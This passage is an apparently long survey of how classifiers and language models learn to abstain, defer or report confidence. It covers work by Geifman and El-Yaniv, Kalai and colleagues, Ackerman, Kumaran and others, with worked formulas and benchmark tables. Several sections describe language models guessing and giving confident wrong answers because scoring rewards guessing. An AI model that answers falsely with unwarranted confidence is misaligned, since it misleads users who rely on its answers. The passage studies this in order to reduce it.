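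Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was right 93.5% of the time. With a target error rate of 1%, the network answered 79% of new test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On the much larger ImageNet collection, they report a guaranteed error rate of 2% at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five.

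However, the reported bounds seem too low for δ = 0.001. At the 1% target, the threshold accepted about 3,910 of roughly 5,000 held-out images, including about 31 errors. For those counts, the paper's equation gives a bound of about 1.5%, not the reported 0.99%. The method is sound, and the test results stayed within the targets, but these thresholds support a weaker guarantee than the one stated.

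With less held-out data, a classifier must reject more inputs to guarantee the same error rate. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, used a similar bound with 1,000 held-out images and a 5% target. With the best of five confidence scores, the classifier answered 85% of test images with a 2% error rate, so it rejected many images that it could have answered within the target. With 250 held-out images, no threshold on two of the five scores could guarantee a 5% error rate.

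All these guarantees concern the average error rate over many cases drawn from the same source as the held-out examples. They don't apply to any single image, and they no longer hold if the source changes.

### Training a network to report confidence

The 2017 method works with any confidence score, but a score that ranks predictions poorly reduces coverage. Over the next few years, researchers tried to improve the ranking by training an extra part of the network.

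DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, compare their method to an exam in which students can ask for hints at a small penalty. A good student asks for hints only on the questions she is unsure about, so the number of hints shows how confident she is. They added a branch to a classifier that outputs a confidence, c, between 0 and 1. During training, the program mixes the network's class probabilities, p, with the correct answer, y, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

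p′ = c × p + (1 − c) × y

loss = −log p′(true class) − λ log c.

The first part of the loss falls when the network gets more of the answer, and the second part charges for the hint. Suppose λ is 0.25 and the network gives the true class a probability of 0.5. With no hint (c = 1), the loss is 0.69. With c = 0.4, the mixed probability is 0.8 and the total loss falls to 0.45, which is the lowest possible. For a single training example where the true class has probability p, the best value is

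c = λ / [(1 + λ)(1 − p)],

or 1 if this comes out above 1. With λ = 0.25, the best confidence is 1 whenever p is at least 0.8, and drops to 0.22 when p is 0.1. The branch therefore learns to predict from the image how much probability the classifier will give to the true class, though nobody has labelled any image with a confidence.

During training, the network's confidence tended to drift to 1 for every image, so DeVries and Taylor kept adjusting λ to hold the average penalty near a fixed budget. They gave hints only half the time because some networks relied on them instead of learning hard distinctions. They also distorted the training images, because a network that classifies every training image correctly has no errors from which to learn confidence.

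ConfidNet, which Charles Corbière and his co-workers introduced in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), leaves the classifier as it is and trains a second network to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Its loss is the squared difference between its output, ĉ, and that probability:

loss = (ĉ − p(true class))².

Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.60 for two photographs, one of a cat and one of a dog, and gives "dog" 0.35 for the second. The largest probability is the same for both, although only the first answer is right. ConfidNet's training target is the probability of the true class, which is 0.60 for the cat and 0.35 for the dog, so it can learn to separate them if such photographs differ in some visible way. A true-class probability above 0.5 always means that the classifier is right. The researchers also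 tried training directly on whether each answer was right or wrong, a more obvious target that gives the network less information about near misses. In *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a deeper ConfidNet estimated confidence no better than a small one.

### Training the choice to abstain

Both of these methods produce a score and leave the threshold until later. SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2019, trains the choice to answer along with the answer itself. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes it as the first deliberate attempt to build selective classification into a network's architecture. Its selection head outputs a number, gᵢ, between 0 and 1 for each training image. With ℓᵢ for the classification loss on that image and c now for the coverage that the user wants, the main part of the loss is

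Σ gᵢℓᵢ / Σ gᵢ + λ × max(0, c − average of gᵢ)².

The first term is the selective risk, and the second penalizes answering too few images. Take four images with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. If the network answers all four, the first term is 0.65. If it drops the last one, the term falls to 0.2 and coverage falls to 75%. With a target of 75%, there is no penalty, so dropping the image is better. With a target of 90% and λ = 32, the penalty is 0.72 and the total is 0.92, so keeping the image is better because the total is then only 0.65. During training, an auxiliary head has to classify every image, because otherwise the shared layers would learn little from the images that the selection head drops. The network is tuned to one level of coverage, so a user who wants another may need to train it again.

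Deep Gamblers, also from 2019, instead adds "abstain" to the list of classes. It treats the network as a gambler who spreads money over the classes and can keep some in reserve. If the bet on the true class pays o for each unit staked, the loss is

loss = −log[p(true class) + p(abstain) / o].

A gambler should keep everything in reserve when no class has a probability above 1/o. With o = 1.25, this threshold is 0.8, which equals Chow's threshold for a rejection cost of 0.2. Above that threshold, the best reserve shrinks gradually. With two classes, it is half when the more likely class has a probability of 0.9 and a quarter when that probability is 0.95. The reserve can therefore serve as a measure of uncertainty, and the user can still choose a threshold after training. But the network learns how much to reserve from training examples, so the reserve's reliability depends on how well the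 network has learned to predict its own errors.

### Deferring to an expert

Each method so far treats all rejected cases alike. If they go to a person, what matters is whether that person would do better. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed training a model on the errors of the whole team. For a case that the model defers with probability s, the loss is

(1 − s) × model's loss + s × expert's loss.

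To train it, they need a record of what the expert decided in past cases as well as the correct answers.

Suppose a clinic has equal numbers of two kinds of scan. On the first kind, the model is right 90% of the time and the doctor 95%. On the second, the model is right 70% of the time and the doctor 60%. A confidence threshold that sends half the scans to the doctor would send the second kind, where the model is less sure, and the team would be right 75% of the time. Sending the first kind instead raises this to 82.5%. In Chow's terms, the cost of rejection equals the expert's chance of error on each case, rather than a fixed value.

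Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave this idea a simpler loss in 2020. Their network has one output for each class and one for "defer", and a softmax turns them into probabilities. The loss on a training example is

−log p(true class) − log p(defer)

with the second term included only if the expert got that example right. Suppose two classes have true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the expert is right 80% of the time on such cases. The loss is then lowest when the three outputs are in the proportion 0.7 : 0.3 : 0.8, or 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. "Defer" is the largest, as it should be, because the expert's 80% beats the model's 70%. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the lowest loss therefore leads to the best choice of whom to trust. However, if the expert changes, or starts to rely on the model, the old records may no longer describe how well the expert will do.

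### Learned heads against a plain threshold

These losses all make sense in theory, but a threshold on the largest softmax probability is trivial to add and was already a strong competitor in 2017. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared it with a method that runs the network many times with random units switched off and measures how much the answer varies. At 60% coverage on ImageNet, the error rate was 10% with the threshold and over 20% with the other method.

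Recent tests suggest that learned heads have little or no advantage in catching ordinary errors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 confidence scores on four sets of small images. They trained networks with a ConfidNet head, with DeVries and Taylor's branch and with the Deep Gamblers loss. On new images from the same source, the learned scores were among the best, but so were the largest softmax probability and a related score from the same outputs. The benchmark did not include SelectiveNet or deferral. Its statistical tests did not correct for the many comparisons, though the main groupings held when the researchers added a correction.

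Gogulapati's smaller test had a similar result. It compared scores by *AUROC*, here the probability that a randomly chosen error is rated less reliable than a randomly chosen correct answer. The largest softmax probability scored 0.923. A measure of the distance between an image's internal features and those typical of its predicted class scored 0.822. A formula fitted to combine this distance with two softmax scores did worse (0.881) than the softmax scores alone. The test covered one network on one dataset, and the fitting sample contained only 76 errors, so the result is better evidence that learning from few errors is difficult than that learned scores perform poorly in general.

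Rabanser and Papernot offer a way to tell when a learned head could help, which is to check whether a separate predictor can spot a model's errors better than the model's own confidence does. If one can, the confidence ranks some cases wrongly and the ranking could be improved. If no predictor can, the ranking is already close to the best available. They also found that recalibration does little for the ranking. Many methods apply the same increasing function to every confidence score, which leaves the order unchanged. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes. For example, logits of 3, 2 and −10 give a top probability of 0.73, and logits of 3, 1 and 1 give 0.79, but at a temperature of 2 these become 0.62 and 0.58, which reverses their order. In the experiments, temperature scaling made confidence match accuracy more closely but barely narrowed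 the gap to a perfect ranking. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed it most, though this requires training and running all five.

Learned confidence heads seem to do better on unfamiliar data in the early papers than in the later ones. DeVries and Taylor trained a network on CIFAR-10, then tested it on a mix of CIFAR-10 images and photographs of other things. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images, softmax probability also accepted 42% of the unfamiliar ones, while the confidence branch accepted only 19%. The gains were smaller with other networks. But softmax probability is a weak baseline here because it ignores the overall size of the logits. Logits of 10 and 7 give the same top probability, 0.95, as logits of 3 and 0, although the second pair may come from an image that hardly resembles anything in the training data.

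Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier included scores that keep this information. On mildly unfamiliar images, the largest logit and the *energy* score (the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits) worked best for networks trained from scratch. On more unfamiliar images, the best scores were mostly those that compared an image's internal features with those of the training classes. Other scores worked best for fine-tuned vision transformers, a different type of network. Neither the learned heads nor the plain softmax threshold was consistently best on unfamiliar images, so the early advantage over softmax probably reflects the weakness of that baseline.

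Rabanser and Papernot also found that selective classifiers fell further behind a perfect ranking when the test images were more heavily corrupted. The same happened in a cancer-detection task when the tissue slides came from a different hospital. A hospital adopting such a system would therefore need its own labelled slides to set the threshold, whichever score the system uses.

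## Training language models to judge their own knowledge and abstain

With an image classifier, a program decides whether to reject a case by comparing the classifier's score with a threshold. A language model can abstain without such a program because it can produce the words "I don't know" as its answer. Whether it does depends on how probable training has made those words after that question, compared with an answer such as a name or a date.

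Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers use example answers and rewards to make it more useful. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining produces false answers and that post-training fails to remove them, partly because developers' grading methods reward guessing.

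### Why pretraining produces false answers

The argument about pretraining compares writing a statement with judging one. Imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of plausible false ones. Any language model can take it if we count a statement as "judged true" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. If T is the number of true ones, Kalai and colleagues prove that

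rate of false statements written ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − T/E − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability of statements above the cut-off under the model and their total probability in its training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For birthdays, T/E is small too, because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. A model that misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays should therefore write false statements about them at least about 20% of the time.

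Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are the hardest for a model to judge. Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because these appear many times in the training text.

A model could still avoid false answers by always responding "I don't know," but it would then match its training text poorly, and pretraining rewards only a good match. Any tendency to abstain at the right moments therefore has to come mostly from post-training.

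### Scoring with and without a penalty

Most tests of language models count only correct answers, so under the payoff rule guessing is always worthwhile. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows of the table show those results scored under different penalties.

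| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Average score, no penalty | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Average score, errors lose 1 point | −0.04 | −0.51 |
| Average score, errors lose 3 points | −0.56 | −2.01 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini scores slightly higher than the other model, although it is wrong almost three times as often. With any penalty above about 0.04 points, the other model scores higher. With a penalty of 1 point, both score lower than a model that always abstains.

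Evaluations encourage guessing mostly indirectly, because developers use scores to choose training data and methods. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause false answers. The effect becomes direct when the same right-or-wrong grade is the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat responses that scored higher than its other attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, and only correct answers score a point, its answers average 0.1 points and its abstentions score 0, so training pushes it towards answering. If errors lose 1 point, its answers average −0.8 points, and training pushes it towards abstaining.

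Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave a little. They propose stating the penalty for errors in each question. For example, the instructions could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because an error loses 9 points and abstaining loses none.

Kalai and his co-workers published a later version of this work in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), which includes a comparison similar to an animal's forced trials. They gave GPT-5-mini and o4-mini the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, the second time with instructions to always make a best guess. In the first run, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right, compared with 20.6% for o4-mini. When told to guess, it abstained on only 1.5% and got 21.8%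 right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini was therefore less accurate in the first run because it abstained so often, even though it could answer at least as many questions correctly as o4-mini.

These figures also show roughly how well GPT-5-mini chose what to decline. In the second run it answered an extra 61.7% of the questions, which added only 5.8 percentage points of correct answers. If its other answers stayed about as good, it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it answered in the first run. The model could have achieved this large difference by recognizing difficult kinds of question, without any signal that distinguishes between equally difficult questions.

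### Rewards for predictions and for words

One way to make abstention selective is to train a model to predict its own success. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and co-workers trained language models with an added head that estimated the probability that the model would know the answer to a question. Unlike the confidence heads for image classifiers, this head makes its estimate before the model answers. To create the training data, the model answered each question many times. If 20 out of 30 answers were right, the head's loss was lowest when it predicted 0.67. Training therefore rewarded accurate forecasts and gave no reward for abstaining. The ability to forecast generalized only partly to new kinds of question.

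A more direct method is to fine-tune the model on examples of "I don't know". Developers ask it questions with known answers, then train it on the correct answer where it was right and on "I don't know" where it was wrong. In a 2023 variant called R-Tuning, the training text keeps the answer and adds a statement that the model is sure or unsure. Both methods train the model to give a high probability to the words in the examples. The model could do this by responding to its own lack of knowledge, or just by learning which topics usually go with "I don't know", much as an associative learner avoids certain stimuli.

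Training also rewards a model for stating things it doesn't know if the training examples include correct answers to questions the model could not answer. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and co-workers in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced false answers and later increased them.

Developers can also fine-tune a model to state its confidence as a number, by rewarding it for reproducing a target number for each question. Mark Steyvers, Catarina Belém and Padhraic Smyth reported in 2025 that such training made stated confidence match accuracy more closely and better distinguish correct answers from errors. The gains extended to medical and legal questions that the models had not trained on. But a model trained to rate single questions became no better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and training on that choice did not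 improve ratings of single questions. A better general sense of what the model knows should help with both tasks, so the training seems to have taught something closer to a particular way of reporting confidence.

### Rewards for abstaining and for calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the result of its response, so the model doesn't need an example text to copy. The simplest change to the reward is to stop treating abstentions as errors. TruthRL, a method from 2025, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 50%.

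Rewarding abstention more than a wrong answer only works if the model sometimes abstains during training. If it always answers, it can't learn that abstaining would have received a higher reward. Some training methods only compare a model's attempts at the same question with each other, so the model learns nothing from a question if all its attempts are wrong. A developer may therefore have to fine-tune the model on examples of abstaining first.

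A second kind of reward pays for accurate confidence. Mehul Damani and co-workers proposed one in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), where the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, the reward is

y − (q − y)².

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. If it outputs a confidence of 100%, it loses an average of 0.30 through the second term. If it outputs 70%, it loses an average of 0.21, the smallest possible loss. Exaggerating its confidence therefore lowers its average reward.

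A model also earns more of this reward if it can tell easy questions from hard ones. A model that is right 70% of the time overall could state 70% for every question and be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for deciding when to abstain. If it instead correctly stated 95% for half the questions and 45% for the other half, its average loss would fall from 0.21 to about 0.15. Damani and co-workers found that their reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse.

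### What ten models learned about their own accuracy

A reward for predicting success doesn't determine which signal a model uses to predict it. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied this using ten models with publicly available parameters. The models came from the Qwen, Llama, Phi and Mistral families, and each could run on a single graphics processor.

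The researchers used multiple-choice questions with four or ten options on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. They kept whole topics out of training, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, and used them for testing. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so the researchers could read the probability of each option directly. They defined a model's *accuracy* on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option, and its *output consistency* as

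1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally probable and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 0.94 and each of the other three 0.02. Its consistency is 0.79. If its favorite option is correct, its accuracy is 0.94. If the favorite is wrong, its accuracy is 0.02, but its consistency is still 0.79.

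Before training, the researchers asked each model to estimate, as a percentage, its chance of getting a question right, without answering it. These estimates were almost unrelated to accuracy (the average correlation was 0.04). The researchers then added a small set of trainable weights and a *linear probe*, which computes a single number as a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. Training pushed this number toward the model's accuracy on each question. The correlation rose to 0.73 on topics kept out of training, and it improved for every model and every set of questions.

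Some of this rise may come from replacing a written percentage with a probe, since the researchers made that change at the same time as the training. The trained networks also lost the ability to answer questions, so each was in effect a separate judge of the original model. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn about its knowledge, but not that the model would use what it learned to abstain.

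Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with both accuracy and consistency. On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. On arithmetic, it correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On average across all ten models, confidence correlated more strongly with consistency on medicine and academic subjects, and with accuracy on arithmetic.

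Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test used easy multiplications, and training had included harder multiplications as well as easy additions and subtractions. Ophthalmology is much less like the other medical topics. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine and academic subjects, the models' confidence also followed consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy as the questions became less like the training data.

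The models learned to follow consistency early in training, and later learned how accurate they were on individual training questions. Consistency is easy to read from a network's final outputs, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. The overall correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, and the special advantage of accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared. Confidence still followed consistency, so the probe was not just copying the final probabilities.

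Yax and colleagues call the use of consistency first-person metacognition, because the model relies on a property of its own state. They compare the use of accuracy to a third-person judgment, like that of an observer who has learned which topics a student is good at. The distinction is useful, but the labels make the result sound more absolute than it is. Consistency and accuracy usually rise together, so confidence on the medical questions was still a good guide to accuracy. The experiment also covered only small models, compressed to save memory, answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning.

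### Why repeated errors go undetected

The two signals differ most when a model reliably picks the same wrong answer. Yax and colleagues point out that training text contains false claims, and a model can learn a false claim as firmly as a true one. In the example above, the model gives its top option 0.94 whether that option is right or wrong. If confidence follows consistency, any threshold that accepts the correct answer will also accept the wrong one. Asking the question again doesn't help, because the model will nearly always repeat its answer.

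This happened in the medical results. Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of blind guessing among four options, although its accuracy on many questions was close to zero. To predict an accuracy of 2%, the judge would need information that the model's top answer was wrong, and a model with that information could have used it to choose a different answer. Confident errors are therefore hard to detect for much the same reason the model makes them. An outside record of the model's past mistakes could help, but in this experiment such knowledge did not generalize far beyond the questions it came from.

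*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews other evidence that language models give false answers with high certainty across many tasks. It also cites work in which models that reason at length reinforced their mistakes when they reflected on them.

The *Nature* experiments show roughly how many errors remain after a consistency check in larger models. In February 2026 the researchers had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table shows the results without and with this check. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the accuracy and penalized scores in the *Nature* paper, and rounding could shift them by about a percentage point.

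| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models, but only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. That model had already abstained on a third of the questions. These may have included many on which its answers would have varied, which would leave a larger share of consistent errors. For every model, a substantial number of wrong answers remained because the model gave the same wrong answer twice, or at least judged its two answers to agree.

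The check also reduced the number of correct answers each model gave, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved every model's score, whatever the penalty for an error. Even with the rule stated, all four models scored below zero without the check when an error lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

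### Unanswerable questions and reasoning training

Some benchmarks, unlike SimpleQA, include questions that nobody could answer as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some with unknown answers, false premises, missing details or outdated information. Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones.

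Abstaining on these questions can require a different ability from abstaining because an answer is likely to be wrong. If a problem gives a train's speed but not the length of its journey, a model can see from the text that it can't work out the travel time, without estimating its own knowledge. A high score on AbstentionBench could therefore reflect careful reading more than uncertainty monitoring, and a model that monitors its knowledge well could still score low because it reads carelessly.

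*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports a similar failure on questions that don't specify what they refer to. Models usually asked for clarification or answered as if nothing was missing. Only 27 of the 471 answers they attempted (5.7%) began by stating an assumption or pointing out the missing context. More generally, the wording of answers was a poor guide to their accuracy. Models expressed doubt in 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their correct ones, so using expressed doubt to identify wrong answers gives an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

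Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering, reduced abstention performance by an average of 24%, even in mathematics and science, where the models had received this training. The reason may be how the training rewards answers. If every practice problem has a solution and only the correct one is rewarded, the model is never rewarded for abstaining.

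Models may still be able to recognize an unsolvable problem after this training. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem can be solved but often fail to abstain when it can't. If so, better detection alone would not make them abstain, because training also has to teach them to use the signal they already have when deciding whether to answer.

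## Opt-out tests given to language models

A model can have a usable signal of its own uncertainty and still answer every question, so researchers need to test whether it acts on that signal. Asking the model about itself is a poor test. Ackerman (2025) points out in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* that language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, including people's accounts of their own thoughts, and can imitate those accounts convincingly. He therefore took his methods from research on animals, which can't describe their thoughts.

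In his Delegate Game, a model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. The aim is to maximize the team's correct answers. The prompt begins with 50 earlier questions and shows which ones the teammate got right, so the model can estimate the teammate's accuracy. In the payoff rule, an error carries no penalty (c = 0) and passing is worth the teammate's chance of success. If the teammate is right 40% of the time, the model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is above 40%.

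Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025. He used graduate-level science questions and factual questions from SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Before the game, the models answered the same questions without the option to pass. These forced trials showed which questions each model could answer.

### Questions that look hard

A model could decline the right questions without using any information about its own state. For example, a question about the patch history of a video game looks obscure to anyone, and a model may have learned that people seldom know such things. In Hampton's terms, the question's apparent obscurity would be an environmental cue.

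Ackerman measured several such cues, including the question's topic, length, answer type and proportion of non-letter characters. For the science questions, he also had human ratings of difficulty. For models whose output probabilities are available, he added the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

He then calculated a *partial correlation*, which measures how closely two things go together once the influence of others has been removed. With a single cue, the partial correlation between being correct on the forced trial (1) and choosing to answer in the game (2), with the cue (3) removed, is

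(r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √[(1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)]

where each r is an ordinary correlation. Suppose correctness and answering have a correlation of 0.4, which looks like fair self-knowledge. If a question's apparent ease has a correlation of 0.5 with correctness and 0.6 with answering, the partial correlation is only 0.14. Most of the apparent self-knowledge came from how easy the question looked.

Many of the models had partial correlations reliably above zero, but few did so on all four sets of questions. The highest partial correlation for any model on any set was 0.3, which accounts for 9% of the variation left after removing the cues.

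This measure is strict, because a model can use its confidence well and still score low if that confidence predicts correctness poorly. In these models, output probabilities separated correct answers from errors with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. Ackerman therefore also compared the decision to answer with how evenly the model had spread its probability over the options on the forced trial. The partial correlations between the two came close to 0.5 for the best model. The models' decisions seem to depend partly on a signal related to their output probabilities.

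Surface cues often predicted the models' decisions at least as well as the models' past correctness did. Some of these cues misled the models. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted a pass were associated with questions the models were *more* likely to get right. Several models, for example, tended to pass on factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on them.

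### Whether the team benefits

Suppose a model answers 80% of one half of the questions correctly and 20% of the other half, while its teammate answers 50% of each half correctly. Either alone would score 50%. If the model answers the first half and passes the second to its teammate, the team scores 65%. To score higher together than either would alone, the model must sort the questions by its own chance of success and have a sensible threshold for passing them on.

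Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team outscored its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 points on the short-answer factual ones. In most other cases the team scored well below its better member, so the model would have done better by answering every question or passing every question.

A badly placed threshold explains some of these failures. Nearly all the models passed more often to a better teammate, but some were reluctant to pass even to one with a perfect record. OpenAI's models leaned towards answering in almost every test. Ackerman suspects that post-training gave them this habit. If so, they may have a better signal than their scores reflect. The models' answers in the game differed from their answers on the forced trial nearly 30% of the time, so the signal may also have changed between the two tests.

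The game is vulnerable to what Hampton called response competition, because the model can answer or pass in the same step. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model first outputs only its decision, then sees the question again if it has chosen to answer. The effect became smaller but generally persisted in the models he retested, which he had chosen because they did well in the main game. This version removes competition between the written responses but can't remove competition inside the network, because the model sees the question and can start working out an answer before it decides.

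Ackerman also tried a simpler game with no teammate, in which a correct answer gained a point, an error lost one and passing left the score unchanged. The models' decisions then followed the apparent difficulty of the questions more closely, as did their ratings when he asked how confident they were. An opt-out test for language models can therefore give a misleading result if it doesn't control for surface cues, even when its payoffs look right.

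Newer models did better on all four sets of questions, though the trend on one set was not quite statistically significant. The most recent model in the study dates from August 2025, so current models may score higher.

### Avoiding an answer it cannot see

Ackerman's second test, the Second Chance Game, measures whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman gives the model a question from the forced trials and tells it that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer. A model that can tell what it would have said should now give a different answer. For comparison, Ackerman instead tells the model that its earlier response was lost.

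Many models changed their answers more often after being told they were wrong, though at best about half as often as perfect self-prediction would require. Ackerman checked whether the models were choosing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise to their choices. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both sets of multiple-choice questions that none of these strategies could explain.

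Another explanation needs no self-knowledge. Any model told that an unseen answer was wrong can guess that it was the most plausible option and choose the next most plausible. Giving one model's questions and error messages to a different model would show whether the first has any advantage. The models were also more likely to change answers they had been unsure of, but if they could predict their own answers, they should have found it easiest to avoid the ones they were sure of.

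### Abstaining without a stated threshold

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes a model to abstain. Their experiment, which included the question about the Rosenblatt Award, had four phases. The first was the forced trials, on which GPT-4o got 63.7% right. In the second, the model could also abstain by replying 5.

GPT-4o then answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and abstained on 56.6%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%. It was more likely to abstain when its confidence had been lower on the forced trial. Confidence had about ten times the effect on abstention of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily relevant material could be found on Wikipedia.

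These controls are useful but incomplete. To capture each question's wording, the researchers turned it into 384 numbers representing its meaning, then kept ten summary measures containing 23% of the variation. A cue in the remaining 77% could still have influenced the model. The researchers also left out one of Ackerman's controls, the estimate of how many people would know the answer.

Kumaran and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's implicit threshold at about 77% confidence from the fitted curve. This figure is uncertain because it comes from an analysis that also includes difficulty, while the coefficients they report for confidence alone give a threshold of 56% (2.746 divided by 4.871). Difficulty had so little effect that adding it should hardly have changed the threshold. The curve is also shallow, so GPT-4o often answered when its confidence was below the threshold and abstained when it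 was above.

Three other models behaved similarly, with implicit thresholds of 38% for Gemma 3 27B, 68% for Qwen 80B and 74% for DeepSeek 671B. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. The finding that confidence guides abstention therefore applies to models that abstain fairly often.

### What the fifth option meant

The second-phase prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, so a 5 could mean "none of these is right", a judgment about the options rather than the model's own knowledge. That would be a reasonable answer if none of the four names seemed convincing. The response would then be closer to the capuchins' "middle" response than to opting out.

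Even if 5 meant "I don't know", the model could have chosen it without comparing its confidence with a threshold. Suppose the logit for 5 is always 2. On one question the four names have logits of 3, 1, 0 and 0, so the model picks the first name. On another they have 1.5, 1.2, 1 and 0.5, so it picks 5. Without the fifth option, the model's confidence in its top choice would have been 0.81 on the first question and 0.37 on the second. This forced-trial confidence would predict abstention very well, although the model never calculated it. This is the response-strength model from animal research, with logits in place of learned response tendencies.

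Kumaran and colleagues have some evidence against such a simple account. A model's relative preferences among the four names had changed more since the forced trial when it abstained than when it answered. They interpret this as a sign that the model reassesses the options when its confidence is low. However, any change of prompt may also disturb weak preferences more easily than strong ones, as the changed answers in Ackerman's game suggest.

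### Comparison with a plain threshold

If abstention depends on confidence, we can estimate how much better GPT-4o would have done if a program had rejected its least confident answers. On the forced trials, GPT-4o's confidence separated correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.746. If confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct answers and one for errors, an AUROC of 0.746 means their centers are 0.94 standard deviations apart. If the program then accepted the most confident 43.4% of answers, the same share that GPT-4o gave, about 82% of the accepted answers would be correct.

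The table gives the same estimate for all four models. For Gemma, the published shares of errors and abstentions conflict with the published accuracy, so the table shows ranges.

| Model | Accuracy on forced trials | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions | Estimated accuracy with a plain threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 82% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 78% |
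| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27–31% | 57–60% | 60–61% |

GPT-4o achieved less than a third of the improvement that its confidence scores made possible, while Qwen and DeepSeek achieved about half. The estimate depends on the shape of the curves, but a better signal would widen the gap between the achieved and possible improvement. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o on the separate questions they used for calibration. At that AUROC, the threshold would give about 94%.

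Something other than the chance of being right must therefore influence when these models abstain. Results from Gemma support this. The researchers used the model's internal activity on the forced trials, just before it answered, to predict whether it would abstain in the second phase. This activity predicted abstention well even after they accounted for confidence (an AUROC of 0.77). The information it contained about whether the answer was correct did not help (0.51). They don't know what information, beyond confidence, made the prediction possible.

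### Steering Gemma

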